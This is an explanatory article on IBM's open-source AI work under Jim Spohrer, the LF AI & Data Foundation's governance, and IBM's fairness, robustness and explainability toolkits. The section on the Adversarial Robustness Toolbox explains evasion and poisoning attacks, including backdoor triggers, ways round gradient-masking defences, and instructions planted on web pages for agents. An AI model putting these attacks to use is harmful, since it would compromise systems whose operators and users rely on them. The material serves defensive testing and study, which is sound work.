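# Jim Spohrer, IBM's open-source AI work and the LF AI &amp; Data Foundation

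## Spohrer's job at IBM and the foundation IBM joined

Jim Spohrer is a computer scientist who directed IBM's open-source AI group, Cognitive OpenTech, from 2017 to 2021. IBM builds many of its products on open-source code, which outsiders also write and use, and Spohrer's group handled the AI side of that code. In 2019 IBM joined LF AI, the AI body of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. LF AI became the LF AI & Data Foundation in October 2020. Also in 2020, IBM gave the foundation three toolkits for checking AI models for bias, weakness to attack and unexplained decisions, and Spohrer was elected chair of its technical council.

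### Open source and open governance

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and pass on its code. The licence does not settle who decides what goes into the next version, so a company can publish all of a program's code and still choose its features, reject outsiders' changes and own its name. Under open governance, contributors from several organisations make those decisions by published rules, and no single company can make them alone.

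The difference matters most to competitors. Suppose a firm sells a service that runs on a rival's open-source program. The licence lets the firm keep using the code, but the rival can steer the next version towards its own products. The firm could split off its own version, called a fork, but its engineers would have to carry over every later fix themselves. If the rival hands the project to a non-profit foundation instead, the firm gains a say in the project and a reason to put engineers to work on it. The rival gives up some control but benefits from their work.

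Foundations also do a lot of administrative work. In slides for an April 2020 project meeting, LF AI Foundation (2020) listed dedicated staff, a formal charter, mailing lists, events, licence checks, legal defence and trademark management. Trademark management matters because the owner of a project's name can decide who may use it.

IBM has pushed for open governance for years, and its staff give commercial reasons. Topol, Sepi and colleagues, in *IBM's approach to open technology*, write that the company's products "succeed in proportion to the success of the communities" around the code. IBM sends its fixes back to the shared project, they explain, because maintaining a separate version would cost it more. Their example is Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines: IBM's cloud service uses the same code that everyone else can download. Before IBM invests in a project,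 its staff check five things:

- the licence
- whether outsiders have a clear way to contribute code
- whether several vendors sell products based on the project
- whether contributors can rise in standing
- whether the governance is really open

Technical quality counts too, but Topol and his co-authors treat it as the easier thing to fix later.

IBM gives supporting examples in a history of its open-source work. Google started Kubernetes, and in 2015 IBM helped launch a foundation to govern it. IBM wrote the first 44,000 lines of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain system, and gave them to a Linux Foundation project on the grounds that no single vendor should control the technology. Nearly 300 engineers from 40 companies later contributed to its releases.

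IBM chose these examples itself, and they all turned out well. Several of the projects IBM wanted under open governance, including Kubernetes, Docker and Cloud Foundry, had begun at other companies, so the change gave IBM influence over code it needed but did not control. That is a good reason for IBM to favour open governance, but weaker evidence that it makes better software. Topol also has a stake in both IBM and the foundation, since he directs open technologies at IBM and, according to Nicoud in *IBM contributes key open-source projects to Linux Foundation*, chairs the governing board of LF AI & Data.

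### Spohrer's route to the job

After earning a physics degree at MIT, Spohrer worked on machine learning for speech recognition from 1978 to 1982 at Verbex, a Massachusetts company that Exxon's venture business bought. Verbex sold the results as proprietary hardware and software. He then earned a doctorate in computer science and AI at Yale, and in 1989 he joined Apple, where he built and managed multimedia tutoring systems. In a June 2021 résumé, he describes the Apple systems as a hybrid of open-source and proprietary work, the earliest mention of open source in his account of his career.

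Spohrer moved to IBM in 1999 and held three posts there before his open-source role. Until 2002 he was director and chief technology officer of the group that dealt with venture capital firms and their start-ups. From 2002 to 2009 he led research on services at IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose. He is best known for this work, which helped establish "service science", the study of how organisations create value for one another. From 2009 to 2017 he ran IBM's programmes with universities.

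Much of this work was with people outside IBM. Spohrer sums up his IBM years as "ecosystem development", first with start-ups, then with universities, then with open-source projects. So IBM put its open-source AI under an executive with a doctorate in AI and long experience getting outsiders to cooperate with the company, rather than under a career programmer.

### Cognitive OpenTech and CODAIT

Spohrer gives his title as director of a group that covered Cognitive OpenTech, trusted AI and developer ecosystems. "Cognitive" was IBM's usual word for AI at the time, and "OpenTech" stood for open technology. Trusted AI is IBM's label, later also the foundation's, for work on making AI fair, robust and explainable. A developer ecosystem is the outside programmers who build things with a company's tools. In its biography of Spohrer, LF AI Foundation describes the job as directing IBM's effort to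 build such an ecosystem around open-source AI, and names one team within that effort, the Center for Open-Source Data and AI Technologies (CODAIT).

CODAIT was older than Spohrer's directorship. In June 2015 IBM opened a Spark Technology Center in San Francisco to work on Spark, an open-source engine that speeds up the analysis of large data sets by holding them in memory. In *IBM blesses Spark in its latest big data push* (2015), Darrow reported that IBM had promised to put 3,500 developers on Spark-related work, but said it was unclear where they would all come from. She also wrote that IBM wanted more revenue from data analysis and more programmers on its development platform.

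IBM announced CODAIT in March 2018 at a conference in Las Vegas. The new centre expanded the mission of the Spark Technology Center, according to eWeek's *How IBM Aims to Make AI Commonplace in AppDev, Business* (2018). Two other details confirm that CODAIT grew out of the Spark centre. On GitHub, IBM CODAIT labels an old account "Formerly the Spark Technology Center". IBM also describes Fred Reiss, CODAIT's chief architect, as one of the centre's founding employees. He finished his doctorate in 2006 and then spent nine years at the Almaden laboratory, so he would have moved in about 2015, when the Spark centre opened.

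The team's stated aim was to bring AI to people who understood a practical problem but weren't AI specialists. Its main product for them was the Model Asset Exchange, a free online catalogue of ready-made deep learning models. IBM CODAIT listed 27 models there, including a classifier for toxic comments, a generator of image captions, a detector of dividing cells in breast-cancer images and a weather forecaster trained on records from New York's JFK airport. Developers could download a model in a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run, and start it on a laptop or in the cloud. Other software could then send the model an image or a sentence and receive a result. Developers could also retrain some models on their own data. The models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

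The exchange was open source but lacked open governance. Anyone could take the models or propose a new one, but CODAIT's own maintainers reviewed each proposal and decided whether to accept it.

In July 2019 IBM followed with a companion catalogue for data, the Data Asset eXchange. Reiss explained in The Next Web (2019) that his team wanted one because developers could learn little from public lists of data sets about who owned the data, whether the person posting it had the right to do so, or whether a business could safely use it. His team had gone to great trouble to find usable data for a model that tags the names of people and places in text. BetaNews reported in *IBM helps developers use open source and machine learning* (2019) that IBM staff selected the data sets and published them under open data licences, using a standard Linux Foundation licence where possible.

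IBM also published "code patterns", worked examples that a programmer could copy and adapt. IBM's *Get your hands on the code* listed them as one way for outsiders to take part, along with using the model exchange and joining existing projects. One pattern combined an object detector from the exchange with a web page, so that users could drag and drop the objects it found in a picture.

All of this was free for developers, but at the conference where IBM announced CODAIT, it also launched a paid service for training neural networks. It released the core of that service as open source, so a programmer who learned the free version would find the paid one familiar.

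### ONNX

The catalogues were IBM's own, but Reiss wrote that his team also spent a good part of its time on open-source software that AI developers in general rely on. For Spohrer, the most important outside project was the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX).

ONNX is an open file format for moving trained models between software frameworks. Developers build neural networks in frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, each of which stores them differently. An ONNX file describes the network as a graph of standard operations and includes the numerical weights it learned in training. An engineer can train a model in one framework, export it, and run it with different software or on a different chip. Chip makers can tune their products for ONNX files instead of for every framework separately.

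Facebook and Microsoft introduced the ONNX format in September 2017. A month later, Facebook announced in *ONNX AI format adds partners* (2017) that IBM, AMD, ARM, Huawei, Intel and Qualcomm would also support it. Microsoft said it was responding to growing fragmentation among frameworks, tools and hardware.

Two companies still controlled ONNX, and a common format is only useful if competitors trust it. In November 2019 they moved it to the foundation, which admitted it at the stage reserved for mature projects. LF AI Foundation (2019) presented the move as a step towards making ONNX a vendor-neutral standard, and counted more than 30 companies among the active contributors. The Linux Foundation began taking over the trademark from Facebook. By June 2020, the five people steering the project came from Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia, Amazon and IBM (ONNX Steering Committee, 2020). These companies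 compete in chips and cloud computing but all need the format, and under open governance each had one vote. Spohrer, newly elected, held the IBM seat. Facebook, which had helped to start ONNX, had no seat.

### The foundation and IBM's entry

The Linux Foundation launched its AI body on 26 March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation. The founding members were Amdocs, AT&T, B.Yond, Baidu, Huawei, Nokia, Tech Mahindra, Tencent, Univa and ZTE. They wanted what the Linux Foundation (2018) called "a neutral space" where makers of AI tools could coordinate their work. Most of the ten were telecoms companies or their suppliers, and the launch took place at a networking conference. AT&T and Tech Mahindra contributed the first project, Acumos, a platform for building and sharing AI models. Baidu and Tencent promised to contribute their own code.

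IBM joined the AI foundation on 21 August 2019 as a General Member, a tier below Premier. It was not a founding member, although it already belonged to the top tier of members in the Linux Foundation itself. Intel and Red Hat, the Linux company that IBM later bought, had joined in August 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Deep Learning Foundation Advances Open Source Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Before becoming a member, IBM had worked with the foundation informally, mainly on a project to standardise the machine learning workflow, the steps from raw data to a model in use.

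Todd Moore, IBM's vice president for open technologies and developer ecosystem, gave the company's reasons for joining in the announcement by LF AI Foundation (2019). IBM wanted to lay the groundwork for trusted AI workflows with other companies, its research division was strong in that area, and it built its data and AI products on open-source components. The last is the plainest business reason, since a company that depends on shared code has reason to want to help run it.

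The foundation's officers wanted IBM's name and its knowledge of AI ethics. Ibrahim Haddad, the executive director, expected IBM to help spread AI with clear guidelines on fairness, robustness and explainability. Ofer Hermoni, then chair of the technical council, said that IBM had already been suggesting trusted-AI projects for the foundation to track. Jamil Chawki, who chaired the outreach committee, singled out CODAIT's work. Such praise is routine in press releases, but the officers agreed on what IBM was supposed to contribute, and ten months later the council voted to accept trusted-AI software from the company. ZDNet's report, *IBM joins Linux Foundation AI to promote open source trusted AI workflows*, described a wider concern that companies were adopting AI quickly and had hardly begun to ask whether their models were fair, secure or explainable.

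IBM later moved up to Premier membership. Its own history gives the year as 2023, which is probably a mistake, because the LF AI Foundation quoted Moore on the upgrade before it changed its name in October 2020.

### Who did what at IBM

Spohrer does not appear in the 2019 announcement. Moore spoke for IBM on open technology then and again in 2020, when he, Raghavan and Mojsilovic announced that the foundation would take the three toolkits. Moore later moved to the Linux Foundation, and by 2025 he was a senior vice president there and interim head of LF AI & Data, according to the Linux Foundation's *AI workflows get new open source tools to advance document intelligence*.

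Animesh Singh led IBM's open-source work on trusted AI. He, Christian Kadner and Tommy Chaoping Li later wrote the announcement of a joint IBM and foundation catalogue for data sets, models and workflows. DBTA covered it in *Machine Learning eXchange Provides One-Stop Shop for Trusted Data and AI Artifacts*. In *Foundations*, IBM also credits its staff with co-leading the foundation's Trusted AI Committee.

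Spohrer directed the developer effort and represented IBM on bodies where other companies also had votes. Scientists and engineers at IBM Research built the toolkits.

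## What the donated toolkits do

IBM Research published the three toolkits in 2018 and 2019, before IBM gave them to the foundation. All three are libraries for Python, the usual language for machine learning. A developer loads a data set or a trained model and calls ready-made functions, most of which implement methods from research papers. The functions return measurements, explanations, or altered data and models, but a person still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

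### AI Fairness 360

AIF360 works on tables of records about people. The user specifies which column holds the protected attribute, such as race or sex, which group has historically had the advantage, and which outcome is favourable, such as getting a loan. From these, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, define two basic measures:

- Statistical parity difference is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the advantaged group's. Zero means equal rates, and a negative number means the advantaged group does better.
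- Disparate impact is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, so 1 means equal rates.

Suppose a bank has records of 100 loan applications, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. It approved 30 from A and 15 from B, which gives approval rates of 60% and 30%. The statistical parity difference is -0.3 and the disparate impact is 0.5.

A developer can try to reduce this gap at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by training a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalising the first model when those predictions are correct. Post-processing changes the finished model's output. One such method changes only borderline cases, giving the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the advantaged group. The choice often depends on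 which stages the developer has access to. A bank that buys a finished model from a supplier, for example, can usually change only the output.

Reweighing is a pre-processing method. It leaves the bank's records as they are but gives each one a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has it. Half the applicants are in group A and the bank approved 45% of all applicants, so approved applicants from A would make up 22.5% of the records if group and approval were unrelated. They actually make up 30%, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

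| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 30 | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| A, refused | 20 | 1.375 | 27.5 |
| B, approved | 15 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| B, refused | 35 | about 0.79 | 27.5 |

The weighted approval rate is now 45% for both groups, and disparate impact has risen from 0.5 to 1. During training, a mistake about an approved applicant from B counts twice as much as one about an approved applicant from A.

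A model trained on these records can still be unfair. It won't necessarily approve 45% of each group, because income, postcode and other columns still differ between the groups. Even if it did, it could do badly on equal opportunity difference, another AIF360 measure, which compares how often the model approves good borrowers in each group. Suppose the old decisions were right, so that 60% of A and 30% of B would repay a loan. A model that approves 45% of each group can approve at most three-quarters of the good borrowers in A. In B it can approve all of them, and it must also approve some people who will default. Good borrowers in A would then have a worse chance of approval than those in B, even though the groups' overall approval rates are equal.

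If the bank's staff had wrongly refused many people in B, the old decisions would be a poor guide to who deserves a loan, and equal approval rates might be the better target. The table doesn't show whether that happened. Bellamy and colleagues cite a proof that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They also cite a public dispute over software that predicts reoffending, in which the underlying disagreement was about which measure to use. For that reason, they included 71 measures.

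In 2018 they tested nine methods for reducing bias on 45,222 US census records, 6,167 criminal-justice records and 1,000 German credit records, splitting each set at random 25 times. On the census data, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Changing borderline decisions also helped but reduced accuracy a lot, and two methods designed to equalise error rates made little difference. Results on the small German set varied much more from split to split. In a separate worked example on the census data, reweighing shrank the statistical parity difference between women and men from -0.2021 to -0.0119 on held-back records. The second figure describes the weighted records, not the decisions of a model trained on them.

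### Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

AIF360 deals with harm that nobody may have intended. ART is for testing models against people who attack them on purpose, in four main ways:

- In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Developers can train the model on altered inputs, clean up inputs before the model receives them, or add a detector for suspicious ones.
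- In a poisoning attack, someone plants bad examples in the training data. The usual defence is to find and remove them.
- In an extraction attack, someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Developers can limit queries or return less precise answers.
- In an inference attack, someone uses a model's answers to learn about its training data, such as whether a certain patient's record was in it. Adding carefully chosen noise during training makes this harder.

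The paper by Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, covers evasion and poisoning. Later releases added extraction and inference.

A linear classifier shows why evasion works. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by whether the total is above or below zero. A classifier with 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or -0.1, might give an input a score of +0.8. The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 reduce it by 1.0, to -0.2, and the class changes.

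If the features are pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.1. The attack works because every shift moves the score in the same direction, so the more features an input has, the smaller the shifts can be. With 10,000 such features, shifts of 0.001 would be enough.

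An attacker who has a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows whether increasing each feature would raise or lower the network's error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method shifts every feature by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. It needs only one gradient calculation, so developers also use it to produce altered inputs for training. Stronger attacks take many small steps. An attacker without access to the network can attack a similar model and hope the same input fools both, or estimate the gradient from the network's outputs for repeated queries. Some of ART's attacks need only the class the model predicts.

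Defences are harder to judge than attacks. Feature squeezing, for example, rounds pixel values to a few levels, which removes many small shifts. It also blocks the simple gradient attack, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell which way to shift the pixel. A developer who runs only that attack will think the model is safe, but the network behind the rounding is as weak as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then choose shifts just big enough to push pixels to the next level.

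Defences that rely on random changes to the input have a similar problem, since an attacker can average the gradient over many random changes. ART lets developers calculate or approximate gradients through a defence, or average them over random transformations, and they should do so before trusting a good test result. Randomized smoothing, one of the techniques in the toolbox, has a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes up to a certain size, measured in one particular way.

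Poisoning can be simpler for the attacker. Nicolae and colleagues describe a road-sign model that worked well on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. Someone had built this "backdoor" into the model through its training data. To find poisoned data, ART can record the activity in the network's last hidden layer for every training example in a class, then use it to sort the examples into two clusters. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, one cluster of images labeled as fives turned out to be fours with a small dot in the corner. The method always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so a person or a further test has to decide whether either one is poisoned.

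The 2018 paper is mostly a technical manual. It lists 17 attacks and nine defences against evasion, with the mathematics behind many of them, but it doesn't test them against each other, so it offers little help in deciding which defence to trust.

### AI Explainability 360

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods by the kind of explanation they give, because a refused borrower and a bank's data team want different things from an explanation. It first separates fixed explanations from interactive ones, which let the user ask for more. All eight methods in the toolkit's first release give fixed explanations. The paper then separates methods that explain the data from those that explain the model. A method for models may explain one decision or the whole model.

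AIX360 includes ProtoDash for explaining data. It picks a small number of real records that together represent a data set and weights each by importance. A bank's analysts could look through a dozen typical borrowers instead of 10,000 rows, and might notice that nearly all of them own a home. A loan officer can also use ProtoDash to find past customers who resemble a new applicant.

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) explains a single decision in two parts. It finds the smallest set of facts that would be enough for the model to reach the same decision, and the smallest additions that would change it. A refused applicant might learn that two missed payments and high debt were enough for the refusal, and that a longer credit history would have reversed it. The explanation describes the model but may not help the applicant, who can't quickly acquire a longer history. CEM generally needs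 access to the model's internals.

ProfWeight is a method for explaining a whole model. It uses a complex neural network to decide how much each training example should count, then retrains a simple model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, on the weighted examples. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*, describe a chip maker whose engineers wanted a tree to predict quality during etching. ProfWeight improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then tightened control of some of the factors it identified, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. The toolkit's own makers reported this case. A more accurate tree also doesn't necessarily reach its predictions the same way as the network.

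Developers can avoid that last problem by using a readable model from the start. Another AIX360 method, Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation, learns short if-then rules. The original version relied on an optimisation solver that many users couldn't afford, so IBM's researchers replaced it with an approximate search. In the 2019 paper's tests on 15 data sets, this version gave a worse balance of accuracy and simplicity on average than the original, but a better one than earlier rule-learning methods.

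The best outside evidence for the toolkit's methods comes from a competition run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. IBM's entry used just two rules, each with three conditions, to predict who would repay a home-equity credit line. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO scored the entries on how accurately and quickly data scientists could predict each model's decisions from its explanations, and IBM's entry came first.

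Judging explanations is difficult without such a test. In another case in the 2021 paper, experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations for misclassified customer complaints reasonable, compared with 40% under an earlier approach. But an explanation can look reasonable and still misdescribe the model. AIX360 checks for this with a measure called faithfulness, which replaces each feature in turn with a neutral value and records the model's confidence. If the explanation is good, confidence should fall most when the features it ranks as most important are replaced. The user has to choose the neutral value, which is easy for a greyscale image (a blank pixel) and much harder for a person's income. Arya and colleagues treat such scores as stand-ins for human judgement.

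### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

In early mock-ups of the AIF360 web demonstration, users had to choose a data set, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five measures. Even people who knew AI found this overwhelming, so IBM's designers reduced the first step to choosing a data set.

Outside researchers soon found similar trouble. In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh asked whether the toolkits suited commercial use. They held a focus group, compared six open-source toolkits, interviewed practitioners and then ran a survey. The gaps they found included a steep learning curve, little guidance on choosing a measure, and difficulty fitting the toolkits into existing systems, as Thirunahari summarises in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021),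 Richardson and colleagues had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make decisions in a simulated scenario. According to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025), the toolkits included Aequitas and Google's Fairness Indicators, and the researchers called for tools that were easier to use and worked with more kinds of model. That is useful evidence about fairness toolkits in general, but it isn't a direct test of AIF360.

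In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng and colleagues tested AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. They asked 11 practitioners to think aloud as they worked, then surveyed 56 people. Beginners struggled, and participants wanted the toolkits to teach them more about fairness. The think-aloud sessions show where practitioners got stuck, but 11 people are too few to show how common those problems are.

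Later research suggests that better-known tools haven't fixed this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of industry studies, reports that interviews from 2021 to 2025 kept finding practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but didn't understand distinctions such as disparate impact versus equal opportunity. In a 2023 study it covers, many practitioners ran every available measure without understanding them, then picked some to try to justify calling the model fair, which is easy with 71 measures to choose from.

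The problem may be worse for people without technical training. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested an online dashboard with only four measures, using synthetic data and a single session. It does not establish whether practice would narrow the gap between how well people think they understand the measures and how well they actually understand them.

There are other obstacles to using the toolkits besides understanding them. For *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners about why they adopt fairness toolkits. The main factors were whether people expected the toolkit to work and whether using it was already a habit. The researchers favoured respondents who already knew about fairness tools, so the survey is weaker evidence about developers who have never tried one. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler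 (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts to study how business constraints affect the way companies evaluate fairness.

The law can also discourage people from using the toolkits' methods. US lenders must not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, and must also watch for neutral-looking rules that hurt one group more than another. Reweighing addresses this unequal harm by assigning weights according to group, which a cautious lawyer could see as treating applicants differently. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) found that financial firms regard most methods for removing bias as too legally risky, even where a thorough review might clear them. Staff may choose a technically worse method because it feels safer.

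### Language models and agents

IBM's researchers designed the toolkits before chatbots and AI agents were widely used, and mostly for models that predict a category or a number. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* notes that IBM's guidance limits AIF360 to a narrow set of problems, such as allocating a benefit or assessing risk.

AIF360's measures still work when a language model's output is a decision. If an employer uses a model to screen job applications, a developer can record who got an interview and calculate disparate impact. Reducing the gap is harder, because reweighing requires control of the training data, which a company renting a model doesn't have. A table of interviews also can't show whether a chatbot gives ruder or less helpful answers to one group. Bellamy and colleagues designed the toolkit so that it could be extended to unstructured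 data such as text, but built the first version for tables. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) describes AIF360 as mainly a tool for fixed data sets, with limited support for systems that work in real time.

All four kinds of attack that ART covers can threaten language models. But the evasion methods in the 2018 paper mostly make small numerical changes, and words can't be changed that way. Someone attacking an agent also doesn't have to keep the change small, and can put a whole paragraph of instructions on a web page for the agent to read. The damage depends on what the agent can do, such as send emails or delete files, so testing the model by itself isn't enough.

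AIX360's methods are easiest to apply to a single prediction. CEM searches for a small change that would move an input into another class, but a long written answer has no single class to change. Arya and colleagues listed contrastive explanations for text among the gaps in the first release. A user may also want to know why an agent took 20 steps in a certain order, and explaining any one step would answer only part of that question.

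## How the toolkits passed to the foundation and what became of them

The transfer in 2020 changed who owned the three projects' names and accounts, and whose rules their developers had to follow. It did not change who could use the toolkits, because they were already open source. How much control IBM gave up depends on how the foundation works.

### Who votes

The Linux Foundation's founding charter (2018) set up a Governing Board, several committees under it, and three membership tiers: Premier, General and Associate. Each Premier member gets a seat on the board and a vote on every committee, as LF AI explained when IBM moved up to that tier. General members elect a shared representative to the board. LF AI & Data (2024) approved election rules that allow only people from Premier members to be the board's chair or treasurer. Some universities have joined as Associate members.

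LF AI & Data's Technical Advisory Council (TAC) votes on projects. Each Premier member has one vote, as does each graduated project, meaning a mature project that has passed the foundation's hardest tests. At least half of the voting members must attend, and a simple majority decides most questions. The council elects a chair, who runs the fortnightly meetings, sets the agenda and sits on the Governing Board.

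These rules let a company gain a second vote through a successful project. The slides for LF AI's July *Technical Advisory Council Meeting* (2020) list 12 votes. Bruce Tao of Tencent held two, one for his company and one for the Angel project. Tech Mahindra's staff also held two, so people from these two companies had a third of the votes.

### What a project has to do

In 2020 a project could be in incubation, graduated or emeritus (retired). LF AI (2019) set five core requirements for incubation. In January 2021 the council voted on adding a lower stage, the sandbox, and LF AI Foundation now lists five core requirements for that stage instead:

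- a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that certifies open-source licences
- support from a member of the foundation
- a fit with the foundation's mission
- neutral ownership of assets such as the trademark, web domain and GitHub account
- governance that lets anyone take part in the technical work, member or not

Incubation has become harder to enter since IBM's toolkits joined. LF AI & Data now asks for contributions from at least two organisations, a steering committee, 300 GitHub stars (users star a project to bookmark it) and a silver badge for good development practice. To graduate, a project needs code from at least five organisations, 1,000 stars, a gold badge, a year of steady contributions and a collaboration with another of the foundation's projects. Two-thirds of the council and the Governing Board must then approve.

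Most of these tests assess how popular a project is and how many organisations work on it. None of them assesses whether the software's methods are any good, so a fairness toolkit could graduate without anyone checking whether its measures help a bank treat borrowers fairly.

### Spohrer's election and the June vote

The council chose Spohrer as chair in a ballot that closed on 4 May 2020, and the foundation announced the result on 20 May. IBM was still a General member and had no vote on the council. Spohrer qualified through ONNX, which had a vote as a graduated project, and LF AI & Data recorded him in its election history under ONNX rather than IBM.

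Six weeks later, on 18 June, the council accepted all three of IBM's toolkits into incubation. Animesh Singh, Mathieu Sinn and Michael Hind, all of IBM, had submitted the proposals.

Spohrer, an IBM employee, chaired the council when it voted on IBM's gift, and as chair he was responsible for the agenda. He was the only IBM employee on the voting lists in slides from four weeks before the vote (LF AI, 2020) and in the July slides from four weeks after it. He had at most one vote in 12 or 13. The published agenda and IBM's announcement don't show the vote count or whether he voted or stepped aside.

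On 30 July, Spohrer led a council meeting attended by seven of the 12 voting members, one more than a valid vote required. They admitted Amundsen, a tool for searching a company's data. The minutes list who moved and seconded the motion and mark it "Approved", without a tally (LF AI, 2020).

Spohrer's role was to chair the body that accepted the toolkits. His colleagues wrote the proposals, and IBM had been working with the foundation on trusted AI since the year before his election, so there is little reason to credit him with bringing the toolkits in.

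### What IBM handed over

IBM announced the donation on 29 June, when SiliconANGLE (2020) reported it. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic said in their announcement that the projects still needed a charter, governance rules and new accounts. According to TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation*, the donation gave the Linux Foundation control of the toolkits. A week earlier, Databricks had given the Linux Foundation its machine learning tool MLflow.

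The formal move took until September, and on the 22nd LF AI (2020) announced that the toolkits had arrived "complete with all the legal formalities, new logos, websites and GitHub locations". LF AI didn't mention trademarks separately, although the foundation's rules require neutral ownership of them.

The code moved from IBM's GitHub account to a new account, Trusted-AI. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page of statistics about the project, lists a foundation email address as the account's contact. But in 2025 AIF360's GitHub page still linked to a site run by IBM Research, and the main Python package index still listed the toolkit as "IBM AI Fairness 360".

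IBM also kept its people in charge of the work. The foundation's rules don't require a donor's engineers to give up leadership, and LF AI & Data's *proposing projects*, a table of hosted projects, lists Singh as the technical lead of all three toolkits. By 2025 their lead was Vijay Arya, also of IBM, according to an LF AI & Data list.

IBM gave up the power to close the projects' GitHub account or change their governance on its own, but its staff continued to lead development. That isn't unusual or improper, since the people who wrote a program generally know it best. TechTarget's phrase about control therefore describes the legal position better than the daily work.

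IBM also gained influence. It upgraded to Premier membership after the donation and gained its own seat on the council between 30 July and 10 September. The October slides for LF AI's *Technical Advisory Council Meeting* (2020) show that Susan Malaika took this seat while Spohrer kept ONNX's. IBM staff then held two of the 14 votes, plus the chair.

### The Trusted AI Committee

When the toolkits joined the foundation, it already had a committee for their subject, the Trusted AI Committee, which IBM had helped to set up in 2019. According to LF AI, the other initial participants were AT&T, Amdocs, Ericsson, Orange, Tech Mahindra and Tencent. By mid-2020 more than ten organisations belonged to the committee, and Singh led it with Souad Ouali of Orange and Jeff Cao of Tencent.

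The committee wanted to agree on common definitions, find trusted-AI projects to bring into the foundation, and create a badge or certificate for open-source projects that met its guidelines. Early definitions from LF AI & Data covered three properties that relate closely to software:

- Robustness meant dealing with alterations to data sets and models, including known attacks.
- Explainability meant helping people in different roles understand a model's results.
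- Lineage meant being able to trace where data and models came from, and to reproduce the data.

ART and AIX360 correspond to the first two. Haddad, the foundation's executive director, said in September 2020 that the committee could use the three toolkits to turn its principles into code. Committee members were already trying to build the toolkits into Apache NiFi, which moves data between systems, and Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs the steps of a machine learning project in order. This would let developers run a bias check as part of their usual process, without having to remember to do it separately.

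The committee continued after Spohrer's term ended and was still giving updates to the council in September 2023. LF AI's page of committee members kept listing him after he left IBM, describing him as a retired employee.

### The rest of Spohrer's term

The foundation grew quickly while Spohrer was chair. The project table lists 13 projects that the council had accepted by early May 2020. The council accepted another 18 from the June vote to May 2021, starting with IBM's three.

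Two of the 18 came from a merger on 26 October 2020, when ODPi, a five-year-old non-profit that worked on standards for big data software, joined LF AI to form the LF AI & Data Foundation. Before the merger, LF AI had 25 members and 20 projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *New AI & Data Foundation Combines Industry's Fastest-Growing Open Source Developments* (2020). ODPi added Egeria, which lets different tools exchange descriptions of a company's data, and OpenDS4All, a set of materials for teaching data science.

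Haddad explained the merger by saying that LF AI was already taking in data projects as well as AI ones, and that a single foundation would cost members less. The merger put all the projects under one technical council, chaired by Spohrer. In the announcement, he invited developers to the council's public meetings.

In February 2021 the Governing Board moved elections to the autumn and extended all elected officers' terms, including Spohrer's, to the end of the year. Spohrer resigned before then, and on 14 June 2021 the council elected Nancy Rausch of the software company SAS for the remaining months. She won a further term that November. LF AI & Data's election history lists Vini Jaiswal of TikTok next, in February 2024.

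### ART graduates

Only ART, of the three toolkits, has graduated. The project table gives the date as 15 February 2022, while LF AI & Data's announcement gives December 2021. February is more likely, because the graduation was on the council's agenda for 13 January 2022.

By then ART had more than 2,800 stars and 343 contributors on GitHub. Singh said the toolkit's contributors and users included people from IBM, Intel, Microsoft, General Motors, the US military research agency DARPA and several universities, but he didn't say which of these organisations had written code. Microsoft said that Counterfit, its open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems, builds on toolkits such as ART.

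Graduation also gave ART a vote on the council. Beat Buesser of IBM Research, who led the project, said he would represent it there. Spohrer had joined the council the same way through ONNX, but ART was a project IBM itself had created.

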